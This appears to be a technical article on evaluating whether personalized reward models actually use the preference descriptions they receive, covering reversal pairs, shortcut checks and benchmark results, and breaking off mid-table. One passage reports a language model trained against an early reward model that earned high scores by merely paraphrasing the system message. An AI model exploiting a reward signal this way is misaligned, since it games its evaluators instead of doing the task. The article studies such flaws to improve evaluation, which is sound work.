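# Testing whether text-conditioned reward models respond to the preference description they are given

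## How a reward model takes a written description, and what counts as responding to it

A reward model is a machine-learning model that rates a language model's answers. It takes a prompt (a user's question or request) and a candidate answer, and returns a number meant to represent how good people would find that answer. Developers use reward models mainly to train chatbots, because a program can rate millions of answers, far more than a panel of people could. A text-conditioned reward model also takes a preference description, which is text that describes what a good answer would be like in this case. The same answer can then score high for a reader who wants brevity and low for a reader who wants detail. It is hard to establish whether a given model adjusts its ratings in this way, because a model can ignore the description completely and still agree with most of the choices that people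 have made.

### From recorded choices to scores

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual recipe before proposing a way around part of it. A language model writes two answers to one prompt, and a person marks the better one. Developers then take a language model, add a layer that produces a single number, and fit the whole thing to the marked pairs. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y1 to y2 is

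P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ( r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) ),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the model until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible.

The finished reward model has two main uses. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model stays unchanged. It writes N answers, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried reward models in both roles in *Personalized RewardBench*, with N set to 16.

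A single score per answer works poorly when people want different things. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the simplest case. One user prefers a formal answer to a casual one, another prefers the reverse, and a model fitted to both scores the two answers about equally, which suits neither user. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, trace part of the disagreement to missing information. Human annotators agree on only about 65% of such comparisons, and the better answer to a medical question may well depend on whether a doctor asked it.

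The remedy is to put the missing information into the formula. With a description z, it becomes

P(y1 preferred to y2, given z) = σ( r(x, z, y1) − r(x, z, y2) ).

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, write the training objective for personalized reward models in this form, where z is any information about the user. The difference inside the brackets is the margin. Its sign gives the verdict, which is the answer the model ranks higher of the two.

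### Three forms of model and four kinds of description

A scalar reward model outputs a score directly. In the standard design, as *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes it, the model processes the prompt and answer as one sequence, then multiplies its internal representation of the final token (a list of numbers) by learned weights to get the score. The preference description can go in the prompt, before the answer.

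A pointwise judge is a general language model instructed to grade one answer at a time. *LongRM* (2025), for instance, prompts the judge to write an analysis and then give an integer from 0 to 10. Comparing two grades shows which answer the judge rates higher, though a scale this coarse will often produce ties. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gets a finer scale by computing a pointwise model's score from the probabilities the model assigns to a positive and a negative judgment.

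A pairwise judge sees both answers at once and names the better one. *Omni-Reward* (2025) uses a prompt with a slot for a criterion. The prompt instructs the judge to disregard other aspects, such as overall quality, and to answer A, B or a tie, though it discourages ties. The judge doesn't score each answer separately, and the order of the answers can matter. Hong and colleagues found in a pilot study that swapping the order changed 9.3% of verdicts, so they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. A test of descriptions needs the same precaution, because otherwise an effect of position can be mistaken for an effect of the text.

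A reward model's form has a large effect on its accuracy, even when the model is given no description. Hong and colleagues trained a scalar Bradley–Terry model and a pairwise model from the same base model on the same kind of user choices. Without any user profile, the scalar model correctly predicted 59.5% of held-out choices and the pairwise model 76.9%. A difference between two reward models' test results may therefore come from their form, not only from how they treat descriptions.

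Descriptions come in four kinds. One example in a dataset by Pitis and colleagues, a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, shows two of them side by side.

- A criterion names the feature that matters: the essay "incorporates verified nutritional facts and historical data about pineapple and pizza".
- A scenario gives the situation behind the request: a high-school student is writing the essay for a nutrition class and needs credible facts to satisfy the instructor.
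- A system message is a standing instruction that applies across many prompts. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, used one to tell reward models to put factual correctness ahead of style and length.
- A user profile describes a person. One in *UXBench Pro* presents a well-educated, working-age adult in a major city who uses AI tools heavily, owns a high-end device and tends to judge answers critically.

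These kinds of description require very different amounts of inference. A criterion more or less states the deciding feature. A profile may not mention it at all, so the model has to infer, for example, what a critical city-dweller would want from an essay about pizza. The reward model that Pitis and colleagues trained matched the reference verdict on 98.5% of pairs with a criterion, 96.2% with a scenario and 80.3% with a profile. A model that fails on profiles may therefore be using the description but inferring the wrong preference from it. Some systems give the model a user's past choices instead of a description, which leaves even more to infer.

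### How scores can move while the verdict stays put

It is tempting to test a text-conditioned model by changing the description and watching the score. This does not work. Suppose the score splits into two parts:

r(x, z, y) = g(x, y) + h(x, z).

The first part depends on the prompt and the answer, the second on the prompt and the description. For two answers to the same prompt under the same description, the margin is

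[ g(x, y1) + h(x, z) ] − [ g(x, y2) + h(x, z) ] = g(x, y1) − g(x, y2).

The description raises or lowers both scores by the same amount, so the model ranks the two responses as it would with no description.

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and they show that equivalent functions imply the same preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) relies on the same invariance. The argument still holds if the prompt is taken to include the description. Under the standard training objective, the optimal language model gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Adding a term h(x, z) to the reward multiplies every answer's weight by exp(h/β), which cancels when the probabilities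 are normalized. Best-of-N sampling also picks the same answer with or without the term. So if the description affects the reward only through h(x, z), it has no effect on the result of training or best-of-N sampling, even if the scores change with it.

Ordinary training doesn't discourage this shape either, because the Bradley–Terry objective depends only on margins and so doesn't push h up or down. For this reason, Pitis and colleagues compare margins rather than raw scores in their analysis of reward-model error.

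Suppose a user asks what an interest rate is, and there are two answers, one short and one long. Let g be 2.0 for the short answer and 1.2 for the long one. One description asks for brevity and adds 0.5 to both scores; the other asks for detail and subtracts 0.9 from both. Now suppose the score also includes an interaction, a term that depends on the description and the answer jointly. It adds a fixed amount to the score of the answer that fits the description (the short one for brevity, the long one for detail) and subtracts the same amount from the other.

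| Interaction | Description | Short answer | Long answer | Margin | Probability that the short answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | brevity | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| none | detail | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | brevity | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | brevity | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | detail | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.40 |

With no interaction, switching from the first description to the second lowers every score by 1.4 and leaves the margin between the answers unchanged. A product that discarded all answers scoring below 1.0 would behave differently under the two descriptions, but it would still never rank the long answer first. With an interaction of 0.2, the margin shifts toward the long answer, but the short answer still wins. The long answer wins only when the interaction is 0.6, which shifts the margin enough to overcome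 the model's original 0.8 preference for the short answer.

That starting advantage is the model's default preference, which is the preference it shows when given no description. The stronger the default on a particular pair, the larger the effect a description must have to reverse it. An unchanged preference on a pair with a strong default is therefore weak evidence about whether the model responds to the description, and a changed preference on a near-tie is only slightly better evidence.

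A pairwise judge has no scores to cancel, but it can fail in the same way by choosing the same answer under every description. The design of a scalar model does not rule out an interaction between description and answer, since the network processes them together. Whether it learns to combine them depends on the training data.

### Four separate questions

Whether a model responds to the description is at least four separate questions, and a model that does well on one can fail on another.

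The most basic test is whether the verdict changes at all when a description is added. Pitis and colleagues were surprised to find that models sometimes returned the verdict they would have given with no description, even when the added text was blunt. But a change alone doesn't show that a model is responding to the description, because a judge that picked answers at random would also change its verdicts often.

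So it also matters whether the verdict changes in the right direction. A model that switches to the long answer when the description asks for brevity has in a sense responded, but it is worse than one that ignores the request. To check the direction, a tester must know which answer the description favours, which is easy for "be brief" but often contestable for a profile.

A model's verdicts may change, and even improve, because some text is present, or because the text contains a useful clue unrelated to the preference it expresses. Wang and colleagues gave small scalar models a user's past comparisons as text, with labels marking which answers the user had chosen and rejected. On one dataset this raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%, so the models were clearly using the text. They then swapped the labels, so that the history described a user with the opposite tastes. On average,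 85.95% of the verdicts that had been correct stayed the same. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts such as which questions the user had asked before. Consistent with this, accuracy was only about 53% on new pairs from the same dataset.

The last question is whether the result matches the real person, since a model can apply a description faithfully and still be wrong about the person it describes. Much of the available evidence does not test this. In the profile test by Pitis and colleagues, for example, GPT-4 Turbo labelled the pairs according to five synthetic profiles, so a high score means agreement with GPT-4's reading of a profile. Hong and colleagues used choices from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant. Their best model predicted 76.9% of these without a profile and 81.9% with one. Ten human annotators averaged 82.7% on the same task, but they did not see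 the profiles, so a model that does could score higher. Some of the choices are also inferred, for example when a user asked for a second answer and the researchers assumed that it suited the user better.

The same model shows that the answers can differ. Replacing its profiles with empty text of the same kind changed accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while reversing all seven attributes changed it by 7.26 points, so the content of the profile matters to its verdicts. But a stricter test of whether it applied one attribute, technical proficiency, appropriately found no significant effect. On the evidence so far, the model draws something useful from profiles, but it is not clear that it interprets each part of them correctly.

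### Why nobody notices when a model ignores the description

The standard measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs on which its ranking matches the recorded preference. But default preferences already match most recorded preferences, because people mostly agree that a clear, correct answer is better than a muddled one, even though they disagree about tone and length.

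*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the majority vote matched the individual choices of the five most active annotators in a set of Reddit posts with human-rated summaries. The rates ranged from 81% to 87%, though each annotator's own vote presumably counts towards the majority, which would raise them slightly. A model that had learned the majority view perfectly but had no information about individuals would score in that range for all five annotators. On a synthetic dataset with deliberately opposed preferences, the range was 51% to 59%.

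Even when answer pairs are designed to isolate personal taste, a reward model may be able to choose between them using a general idea of quality. Ma and colleagues generated one answer to satisfy a user's personal requirements and another to avoid them, while trying to keep both good in general. Reward models that saw no profile still reached as much as 75.9% accuracy. A language model that received the actual requirements reached 97.8% to 99.1%, so the requirements were enough to tell the answers apart. Ma and colleagues attribute the success of the models without profiles to overlap between personal requirements and general quality. For example, one user's requirement about communicating with a supervisor is also ordinary professional good sense. Their human ratings suggest a second source. Annotators gave the preferred answers average helpfulness scores of 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5, and the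 others 4.30 to 4.55. A model trained on general quality could use even this small gap.

Under these conditions, accuracy can reveal little about whether a model responds to the descriptions. If the default preference is right on 850 of 1,000 pairs, a model that ignores every description and follows the default scores 85%. A second model that uses the descriptions might change 150 of those verdicts, correcting 75 of the default's errors and introducing 75 new ones. It would also score 85%.

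Preference Bench, a dataset with a written criterion for every pair of answers, is an extreme case. Pitis and colleagues tested Prometheus-2, a judge model trained on the same kind of data, and it scored 95.1% with the criteria and 95.0% without them. On their own dataset, where every pair has two descriptions under which opposite answers are better, the same model scored 50.3% without a description, which is about chance.

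## Choosing answer pairs on which the description decides the outcome

A tester can remove the advantage of the default preference by using reversal pairs. A reversal pair consists of one prompt, two answers and two descriptions, with each description making a different answer correct. This gives two test items, one for each description. A model that ignores descriptions picks the same answer on both items, so it gets one right and one wrong.

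### Why a blind model scores exactly 50%

Call a model blind if its verdict depends only on the prompt and the two answers. Take a reversal pair in which answer y1 is right under description z1 and answer y2 is right under description z2. The blind model has a single margin for both items:

m = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2).

The model picks y1 under both descriptions if m is positive and y2 under both if m is negative. Since y1 is right under z1 and y2 is right under z2, the model scores one out of two either way, and its average over any number of reversal pairs is 50%.

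A model that applies its default preference regardless of the description gets half the points, even if that preference is strong, sensible and shared by almost everyone. So does a model whose scores rise and fall with the description while the margins between answers stay fixed, because only verdicts count. A result above 50% therefore means that some verdicts changed with the description, and that more of them changed in the right direction than in the wrong one.

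The result holds only if ties count as half a point and the test includes both items of each pair. If the tester draws one item at random from each pair, 50% is only the expected score, and with 1,000 items the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. Pitis and colleagues ran nine models on their reversal data without descriptions and got scores between 49.4% and 52.3%, which is the kind of spread such a draw would produce. A pairwise judge that always picks the first answer could score anything from 0% to 100%, depending on how the tester ordered the answers. The tester can restore the 50% by keeping the same order under both descriptions or by running both orders under each.

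### When only some of the items are reversals

Most test sets mix items on which the description decides the outcome with items on which it makes no difference. Suppose that a share p of the items comes from reversal pairs, and that on the others the default preference agrees with the label at a rate a. The accuracy of a blind model is then

0.5p + a(1 − p).

With p = 0.2 and a = 0.9, this gives 0.10 + 0.72, or 82%. A model that gets every reversal item right and does equally well on the rest scores 0.20 + 0.72, or 92%. Responding to descriptions can raise a model's score by at most p/2, which is 10 points here. A more realistic model that gets 80% of the reversal items right gains only 6 points.

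| Share of reversal items (p) | Blind model | 80% right on reversal items | All reversal items right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88.0% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| 0.2 | 82.0% | 88.0% | 92.0% |
| 0.5 | 70.0% | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 80.0% | 100.0% |

*Accuracy on a mixed test set when the default preference is right on 90% of the other items.*

Gains of a few points are hard to attribute, because two reward models can easily differ by 6 points when one has a better base model or a different form. Comparing overall accuracy on a set with few reversals will therefore mostly rank models by how well they judge quality in general.

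The 0.5 in the formula is also correct only if, for every description that favours one answer, the set contains another that favours the other answer. Descriptions collected from real people are unlikely to balance, since more people will side with the default than against it. Agreement for a single user can be far from 50%. In the profile data of Pitis and colleagues, their reward model, given no profile, agreed with 78.0% of one synthetic user's choices and 31.3% of another's, although it averaged 52.8% over all five users. A tester who had used only the first user might have concluded that the model was good at personalization.

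### How Pitis and colleagues built their reversal data

An absurd description, such as a request for a bad answer, can easily reverse a preference. Pitis and colleagues instead wanted pairs in which both descriptions express preferences that a reasonable person might hold. They built this dataset, called Reasonable Preference Reversal, with GPT-4 Turbo in six steps.

1. They took the prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and rated answers, and dropped those with an explicitly correct answer. About 42,000 prompts remained.
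2. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo received six categories of preference, drawn from a list of 40 that ranges from "Scientific Rigor" to "Humor and Entertainment Value". It wrote two specific criteria from these, and then two answers, each designed to win under one criterion. The instructions required both answers to be of high quality.
3. A filtering prompt checked each proposal against five requirements, with an instruction to reject doubtful cases. About 32,000 proposals survived.
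4. GPT-4 Turbo turned each criterion into a scenario of at most 100 words, which was supposed to imply the criterion without stating it.
5. Another filtering prompt checked that each scenario was realistic and clearly favoured the intended answer.
6. Pitis and colleagues removed every pair that had lost one of its halves along the way. This left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing, with no prompt in both sets.

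The request for a five-paragraph essay on pineapple pizza is one of the resulting items. One answer mentions vitamin C and manganese, and traces Hawaiian pizza to Sam Panopoulos in Canada in the 1960s. It wins under the criterion about nutritional facts and historical data. The other answer discusses sales, market reach and supply chains, and it wins under a criterion about economic impact on the food industry. The scenario for the second criterion describes a student preparing for a business studies competition. Without a description there is little to choose between the two answers. (Both are in fact single paragraphs that announce what the essay will cover, so they fall short of the request to about the same degree.)

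The same item shows how easy the data can be, because a program could solve it by counting shared words, without any grasp of preferences. One criterion contains the words "nutritional" and "historical", and the answer that matches it contains "nutritional" and "historically". The rival criterion is about economic impact, and its answer contains the phrase "an economic perspective". The scenarios were not supposed to state the criterion, but one mentions nutritional information and the other mentions economic benefits.

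Pitis and colleagues knowingly accepted this trade-off. They designed the prompts to produce items that people would agree on, even though the items would be rather easy for anyone who knew the description. To check the labels, they judged 100 criteria items and 100 scenario items themselves, without seeing the labels and with the answers in random order. They agreed with 97% of the criteria labels and 95% of the scenario labels. These figures are approximate because the samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for scenarios runs from 90.7% to 99.3%. The checkers had also designed the data. Their agreement is good evidence that the items are clear, but weaker evidence that many users hold such preferences.

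The instructions also limited which preferences the data can test. GPT-4 Turbo was instructed to pair unrelated features instead of direct opposites, such as conciseness and detail, and to exclude criteria about the mere level of detail or simplicity. A high score therefore shows that a model can find the answer with the requested feature. It is weaker evidence that the model would prefer a short answer for one reader and a long one for another, although length is among the most common things that users disagree about. The data are also mostly in English and contain only single exchanges.

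When users are simulated by explicit rules, a tester can build reversals without relying on a language model's judgment. In their label-swapping test, Wang and colleagues first checked that the original history implied one answer. They then swapped some or all of the labels and kept the altered history only if at least one rule-defined user fitted it and every user who fitted it preferred the other answer. The labels are then correct by construction, although rule-defined users are simpler than people.

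### Preference Bench and Multifaceted Bench

A benchmark can supply a written criterion for every item without testing whether a model responds to it. Preference Bench, from *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024), pairs answers generated with a method from *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 writes five answers to each prompt, one intended to earn each score from 1 to 5 on a single criterion. Pairing the five answers in every possible way gives ten pairs per prompt, so 200 prompts give 2,000 pairs.

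Each prompt comes with only one criterion, so the answer written to earn a 5 beats the answer written to earn a 1, and no description ever reverses the result. An answer that a language model deliberately wrote to fail on one criterion is also likely to look poor in general. The prompt itself hints at the criterion too, because GPT-4 wrote the prompts to suit the criteria. A request for an email to one's boss, for instance, suggests that formality matters. The nine models that Pitis and colleagues tested scored between 80.0% and 95.0% on Preference Bench when given no criterion. In the formula, p is close to zero, and the score is almost entirely a.

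To build Multifaceted Bench, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, took 315 prompts from existing benchmarks and had GPT-4 Turbo write three system messages for each, with a reference answer to suit each message. They meant the set for testing language models that write answers. Pitis and colleagues turned it into a test of reward models by pairing answers to the same prompt, which gave 918 items. An answer that is right under its own system message is wrong under the others, so a model that can't see the message has little basis for choosing. Without the system message, eight of the nine models scored between 49.6% and 51.7%, and Prometheus-2 scored 57.3%. Prometheus-2 was the only model that compared the two answers side by side, so their order may explain its higher score.

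A good test needs a blind score near 50%, but that is not enough, because a set with random labels would produce the same score. Multifaceted Bench partly has this problem. Nine annotators checked the items for Lee and colleagues and judged that 23.7% of the reference answers followed the prompt but not the system message, and that a further 6.3% were poor. Lee and colleagues removed only 24 of the 945 items. If neither answer follows the system message on about a quarter of the items, the labels there are close to random, and a perfect reward model would score roughly 88%. This may partly explain why Pitis and colleagues' best model reached only 78.7% with the system messages.

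A tester therefore needs two accuracy figures before looking at any model's result. Good models that are not given the description should score near 50%, while people, or a very capable model, applying the description carefully should score near 100%. The wider the gap between these figures, the more room the test has to show a response to the description.

### Taking Personalized RewardBench apart

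Personalized RewardBench does well on the second figure and poorly on the first. Ma and colleagues started from LaMP-QA, a dataset of questions people had posted, along with their earlier posts. For each question, LaMP-QA lists about five requirements that the asker wanted an answer to cover. The prompt for the preferred answer listed these requirements, while the prompt for the rejected answer presented them as things the user did not expect and the answer should avoid. Both prompts included the user's earlier posts and limited the answer to 100 words. The resulting 2,830 pairs cover three areas: arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture.

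Each question belongs to one user, and the set has no second user for whom the rejected answer would be right, so these are not reversal pairs. Such a user is hard to imagine, because an answer that avoids five things one person wanted is not necessarily what someone else wants.

The earlier requirement about communicating with a supervisor comes from an example that Ma and colleagues took from the top of the society subset without selection. A doctoral student asks whether to tell a supervisor about being bored with the PhD. The preferred answer recommends an open conversation and suggests what to propose in it. The rejected answer advises the student to shift the research towards more interesting topics, but never says whether to tell the supervisor, because the prompt used to generate it ruled that subject out. A model given no information about this student can still detect that only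 one answer addresses the question.

Human ratings suggest that this is not an isolated case. The helpfulness gap is widest in the society subset, where preferred answers average 4.97 and rejected ones 4.30. Relevance shows a similar gap there, at 4.98 against 4.50. Ma and colleagues regard both kinds of answer as high in general quality, and the difference on the personal requirements is far larger, at 4.93 against 1.49. But a helpfulness gap of 0.67 could arise if one rejected answer in three were two points worse and the rest were equal. A model that identified the worse answer in those pairs and guessed on the rest would score 67% without seeing the profile, which is about what many of the tested models achieved without one. Repeating the test without the pairs that have unequal quality ratings would show how much of this accuracy comes from differences in quality.

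Google's Gemini-3-Flash had the best blind score, 75.9% on the lifestyle subset. If a model got that score by always answering some pairs correctly and guessing on the rest, the formula with a = 1 implies that it guessed on about 48% of all pairs. By this rough estimate, only about half the benchmark tests anything that general quality cannot settle, at least for a model that strong.

Gemini-3-Flash was also the model that scored 98% to 99% when given the user's actual requirements. Ma and colleagues call it an oracle in that role and interpret the gap of more than 20 points as room for better personalization. There are two reasons to interpret the oracle's score more narrowly.

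The oracle may have checked answers it wrote itself. According to the main account of the method, Gemini-3-Flash wrote the answers to cover or avoid a list, and it would then have checked them against the same list. According to the implementation notes, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct generated the benchmark instead. The possible overlap is less worrying because Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct also scored the answers against the requirements, so whichever model wrote them, the other could tell them apart. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct agreed with the human annotators about which answer was better on 97.5% of the pairs.

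A more serious limitation is that the oracle received the requirements themselves. A personalized reward model normally receives only the profile, which in this benchmark consists of up to ten earlier posts, and has to infer the requirements. Those posts may not show that the person wants a comparison of research methods in this answer. The oracle's score is a ceiling for models that receive explicit criteria, but the ceiling is lower by an unknown amount for models that receive profiles, so part of the 20-point gap may be impossible to close.

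### Checking for shortcuts

A shortcut is any feature that lets a model predict the label without applying the description to the answers. The standard way to look for one is to withhold part of the input and measure how much accuracy remains.

| Check | What the model or program receives | What a score above chance indicates |
|---|---|---|
| No description | Prompt and both answers | The default preference predicts the label |
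| Answer only | Both answers, without prompt or description | The right answers are better or differently written in themselves |
| Style classifier | Counts of common words, sentence length, punctuation | The right answers have a recognizable style |
| Description only | The description, without any answer | The wording of the description predicts the label |
| Word overlap | Description and answers, compared by shared words | Matching vocabulary is enough to solve the items |

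It helps to run the first two checks together. In the bored student example, a model can't tell that the rejected answer avoids the question unless it is given the question, so the no-description check would detect the flaw but the answer-only check might miss it.

Ma and colleagues trained two style classifiers on 80% of the users in their benchmark and tested them on the rest. One used only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as articles and prepositions. The other used five simple measures, including length and punctuation. They distinguished preferred from rejected answers with 61.4% to 65.0% accuracy. Ma and colleagues conclude that style doesn't reliably identify the preferred answer. That is reasonable, but the classifiers were well above chance, and on the arts subset the better one matched or beat about half of the off-the-shelf reward models. This comparison somewhat favors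 the classifiers, because they had trained on the benchmark and most of the reward models had not. Still, function words predicted the label 65% of the time, so the way the benchmark was made left a detectable trace in its answers.

A paraphrase test rewrites every answer in different words and checks whether accuracy holds up. Ma and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rewrite the answers, and the accuracy of six scalar reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, which is within sampling error. The comparison is slightly imperfect because some of the scores for the original answers are about 6 points lower than in the main results. The small change makes it unlikely that the reward models relied on particular phrases, but paraphrasing does not remove differences in content. An answer that avoids the question will still avoid it after paraphrasing, so the blind models keep their advantage.

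The description-only check is less familiar. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) applied it to HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which clinicians wrote pass-or-fail criteria. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged whether answers from four language models met each criterion. Bagaria and colleagues trained a classifier to predict these judgments from the text of the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on passes and on fails) was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.5 for always guessing the more common outcome.

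The classifier's raw accuracy is less impressive. For answers by the model Gemma, it was right 82.6% of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 89.4% of the time. It also fell below this baseline for Llama's answers, but beat it for the two medical models. A classifier trained to give rare outcomes more weight can be expected to lose some raw accuracy, so the balanced figure is better evidence that the criteria help predict the outcome.

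The signal need not come from a fault in the judge. Most answers will fail a criterion that requires an exact drug dose, no matter who judges them, and Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that differences in difficulty could explain the association. But a model could agree with most of these labels without reading any answers. Comparing two answers under the same criterion largely avoids this problem, because the criterion is equally hard for both.

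In the prompt that Pitis and colleagues used, the first criterion GPT-4 Turbo wrote always matched the first answer it wrote. If a tester kept that order, a model could learn to recognize first-written criteria and pick the first answer. Randomizing the order of the answers prevents this.

On a complete set of reversal pairs, every check that leaves out the description must score 50%, by the same proof as for a blind model. The only shortcuts that still work use the description, and the most obvious is word overlap. Ma and colleagues measured it with ROUGE-1, a score from 0 to 1 for the words that two texts share. In each area of their benchmark, the preferred answers overlapped with the user's requirements much more than the rejected ones did (0.32 against 0.18 for the arts). They rightly present this as a sign that the difference lies in the requirements, but it also means that a model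 given the requirements could do well by matching words. Lee and colleagues encountered this shortcut when they used early versions of their reward model to train a language model. The reward model gave high scores to answers that merely paraphrased the system message, and they had to add training on general helpfulness to stop it.

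## Comparing verdicts with and without the description

Once a tester has suitable pairs, the simplest experiment is to run the model on them with and without the descriptions and compare the verdicts. This takes little compute and needs no access to the model's internals. But the result is easy to misread, because the gain in accuracy from adding the descriptions depends on the pairs and the rest of the prompt as well as on how the model treats the description.

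### Two runs on the same pairs

Everything except the description should stay fixed: the pairs, the order of the answers, the model's settings and the wording of the prompt. The wording is easy to get wrong. In the template that Pitis and colleagues used for two of their reward models, the version without a description is just a request for the next response in a conversation. The version with a description also includes an instruction to "maximize the score that a reasonable human evaluator would assign", so two things change at once. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) avoided this problem in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, which tested 23 language models as judges of how polite, intimate or offensive a text is. They used the same template for both runs and added only a line with a demographic profile.

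Wording can change verdicts by itself. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), the model Qwen3.5 judged 299 conversations under two versions of the same instructions, one of which required evidence before the verdict. The verdict changed in 24 cases, or 8%, with no dominant direction. Requiring evidence first is a fairly large change, so 8% is only a rough estimate of how often wording alone changes a verdict. A tester can get a better estimate by rewording an irrelevant phrase in the no-description prompt and counting how many verdicts change.

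The analysis should also compare the two runs pair by pair. Let b be the number of pairs that the model gets wrong without the description and right with it, and let c be the number that go the other way. With n pairs in total, the gain in accuracy is

(b − c) / n.

If the description had no systematic effect, each changed pair would be as likely to improve as to get worse, so b would behave like the number of heads in b + c coin tosses. McNemar's exact test gives the probability, in that case, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. On 200 pairs, 15 improvements and 5 losses give a gain of 5 points and a p-value of 0.04, while 30 improvements and 20 losses give the same gain but a p-value of 0.20.

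### What a gain can and cannot establish

If adding the descriptions raises a model's score on a complete set of reversal pairs, that is good evidence that their content matters, because a model that reacts the same way to every description still scores 50%. The extra instruction in Pitis and colleagues' template therefore can't explain a score well above 50% on their reversal data, although a model could still reach such a score by matching words in the description to words in the answer.

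On other test sets, judges can improve when given a profile even if they don't use it correctly, as the politeness ratings collected by Occhipinti and colleagues show. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges' average rating without a profile was 0.38, while human annotators averaged 0.58. Adding a profile tended to raise the judges' ratings, which brought them closer to those of the group named in the profile. But only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which that group differed from the average annotator. Most of the improvement came from correcting the judges' tendency to rate too low, so any text that raised the ratings would have helped.

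A description can also leak the answer. Pitis and colleagues added criteria to 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers. In one version, GPT-4 Turbo saw the prompt and both answers, decided which should win, and wrote a criterion that would lead another judge to the same choice. These criteria raised the accuracy of nine models by 0.9 to 8.4 points. In the other version, GPT-4 Turbo also saw which answer the person had chosen, and the gains were 7.2 to 13.8 points. This second set of criteria was based on the label that the models then had to predict, though it may well also be closer to what people wanted. A developer who must write the description before seeing the user's choice should not expect gains that large.

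### Reversal pairs with criteria and scenarios

The reversal data of Pitis and colleagues gave the first broad picture of how models respond to descriptions. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Without a description, they all scored about 50%. The table shows the scores with a description for the eight models not trained on the reversal data. For comparison, it also shows how much the same models gained from a description on Preference Bench, where one answer is usually better regardless of the description.

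| Model | Reversal pairs, with criterion | Reversal pairs, with scenario | Gain from the criterion on Preference Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 67.9% | 63.4% | −0.4 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.6% | 66.9% | +1.1 |
| Prometheus-2 | 79.9% | 67.5% | +0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 85.0% | 74.5% | +1.5 |
| Mistral RM | 86.7% | 74.9% | +2.1 |
| UltraRM | 87.6% | 77.3% | +2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | +0.6 |
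| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5% | 81.1% | +1.3 |

Including the criterion made a difference of 16 to 41 points on the reversal pairs and at most 2.2 points on Preference Bench. A tester who used only Preference Bench would have concluded that these models barely use criteria.

Accuracy on reversal pairs also gives a minimum for R, the share of pairs where a model gets both halves right. If W is the share where it gets both wrong, accuracy is 0.5 + (R − W)/2. Llama 3 8B, with 67.9% accuracy, therefore reversed its verdict correctly on at least about 36% of the pairs, and possibly not many more. For Llama 3 70B Instruct, the minimum is 85%.

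Every model did worse with scenarios, which imply the deciding feature instead of naming it. The drop was largest for GPT-4 Turbo, at 15.3 points, even though it had written the scenarios. This may be partly because GPT-4 Turbo graded each answer separately with a whole number from 1 to 10, and Pitis and colleagues broke ties at random, which pulls a score towards 50%. Training to follow instructions mattered more than size. The Instruct version of Llama 3 8B beat the plain 70B version by 12.4 points on criteria.

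### Five invented users

Pitis and colleagues also tested whether one profile could serve for many prompts. To make each profile, they took 20 random reversal items, chose the winning answer in each at random, and had GPT-4 Turbo describe a user who would have made those choices. They made 20 profiles and dropped four because GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts under them depended too much on the order of the answers. They then picked five profiles whose verdicts differed from one another on at least a fifth of a small sample, and GPT-4 Turbo labelled the whole test set under each of the five.

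The results with and without a profile are for the reward model that Pitis and colleagues had trained on the reversal data.

| Profile | What the user prefers | Without profile | With profile | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ethical and cultural aspects, scientific detail | 64.9% | 80.8% | 15.9 points |
| 2 | Precise, factual and brief answers | 78.0% | 91.8% | 13.8 |
| 3 | Creative answers with a story or metaphor | 31.3% | 81.5% | 50.2 |
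| 4 | Stories, cultural references, poetic language | 37.0% | 80.1% | 43.1 |
| 5 | Practical and affordable solutions, inclusiveness | 53.0% | 67.2% | 14.2 |

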